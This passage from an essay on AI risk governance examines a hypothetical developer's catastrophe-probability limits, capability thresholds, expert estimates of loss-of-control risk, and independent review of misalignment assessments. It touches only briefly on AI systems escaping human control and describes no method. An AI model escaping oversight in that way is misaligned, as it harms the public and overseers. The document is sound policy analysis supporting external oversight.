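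Tarn could answer with a second limit for larger disasters. To hold expected deaths at 0.01, it would have to keep the chance of an event that kills a million people to at most 1 in 100 million. But its own estimate of the chance of an unlisted scenario is far higher, and it can't show that such a scenario couldn't kill a million people. Tarn could state the second limit as a goal, admit that it can't yet show it meets that goal, and refuse to release any model that gives substantial help with a pathogen capable of spreading worldwide. That refusal would be a capability threshold, and it would protect people from the worst harms better than a probability limit that nobody can check.

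It would take about 300,000 releases without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the risk is no higher than 1 in 100,000, so a record of safe releases can't realistically confirm the estimate. The estimate therefore depends on models and opinion, and the 0.20 for loss of control depends almost entirely on opinion. If one expert said 0.02 and another said 20, the mean would be about 10, and Tarn would have had to leave out the second answer or give it very little weight to arrive at 0.20.

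Publishing each expert's answer would expose such choices but wouldn't make the number reliable. A reviewer could reasonably ask Tarn to treat loss of control separately, with a list of abilities that no released model may have. The estimates are more reliable for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where there are tests and at least some history. Even there, Tarn should apply the limit through capability thresholds that it sets well before a release.

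The fourth part depends on outside reviewers who see the evidence and can say what they think of it. Recent experience shows this is hard to arrange. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto their review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but readers had to trust that this right hadn't made the reviewers more cautious.

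METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, and some secrecy may reduce risk, but readers still have to accept METR's conclusions largely on trust.

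Tarn should therefore promise that reviewers may always publish their estimate of the mean, the factors they disagree on, and a description of anything the company removed. A company that chooses its own reviewers can also favour agreeable ones without asking for a particular answer. Anthropic bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and its trust has to approve the choice. Those rules are worth copying, but it would be better still if a regulator appointed the reviewers and paid them from a levy on all developers, so that they couldn't lose their next contract over a harsh review.

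The estimate for biological weapons could easily double or halve depending on what counts as a material contribution. If a terrorist used Tarn's model to translate a laboratory manual, for example, lawyers for Tarn and for the victims would disagree about whether the model had made one. Tarn can reduce this problem by publishing a dozen examples with its verdict on each, and by using the same examples when it asks experts for their estimates.

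No public body yet has the job of granting exceptions, so for now Tarn's fifth rule allows none. That would do little harm in most years, but in an emergency, such as the earlier example of a model that speeds up work on a vaccine, the rule could lead to deaths while governments worked out who was allowed to decide. Tarn could ask its national regulator to name a body in advance. It should not write an emergency clause for itself, because commercial pressure could lead it to declare emergencies too often.

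Tarn's own investors might make the most effective attack on its threshold. They would say that if a rival with no published limit releases a similar model a month later, Tarn has lost customers and protected almost nobody. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of an argument like this. Tarn can reply that its threshold counts the deaths its own model may contribute to, whatever anyone else sells, and that a limit dropped when a rival ignores it gives the public no protection when they most need it. But Tarn can't promise the public a low total risk. If five developers each used all of an identical risk budget, the combined chance of a catastrophe would be close to 1 in 2,000 every three years, and a sixth developer without a limit could raise it to any level.
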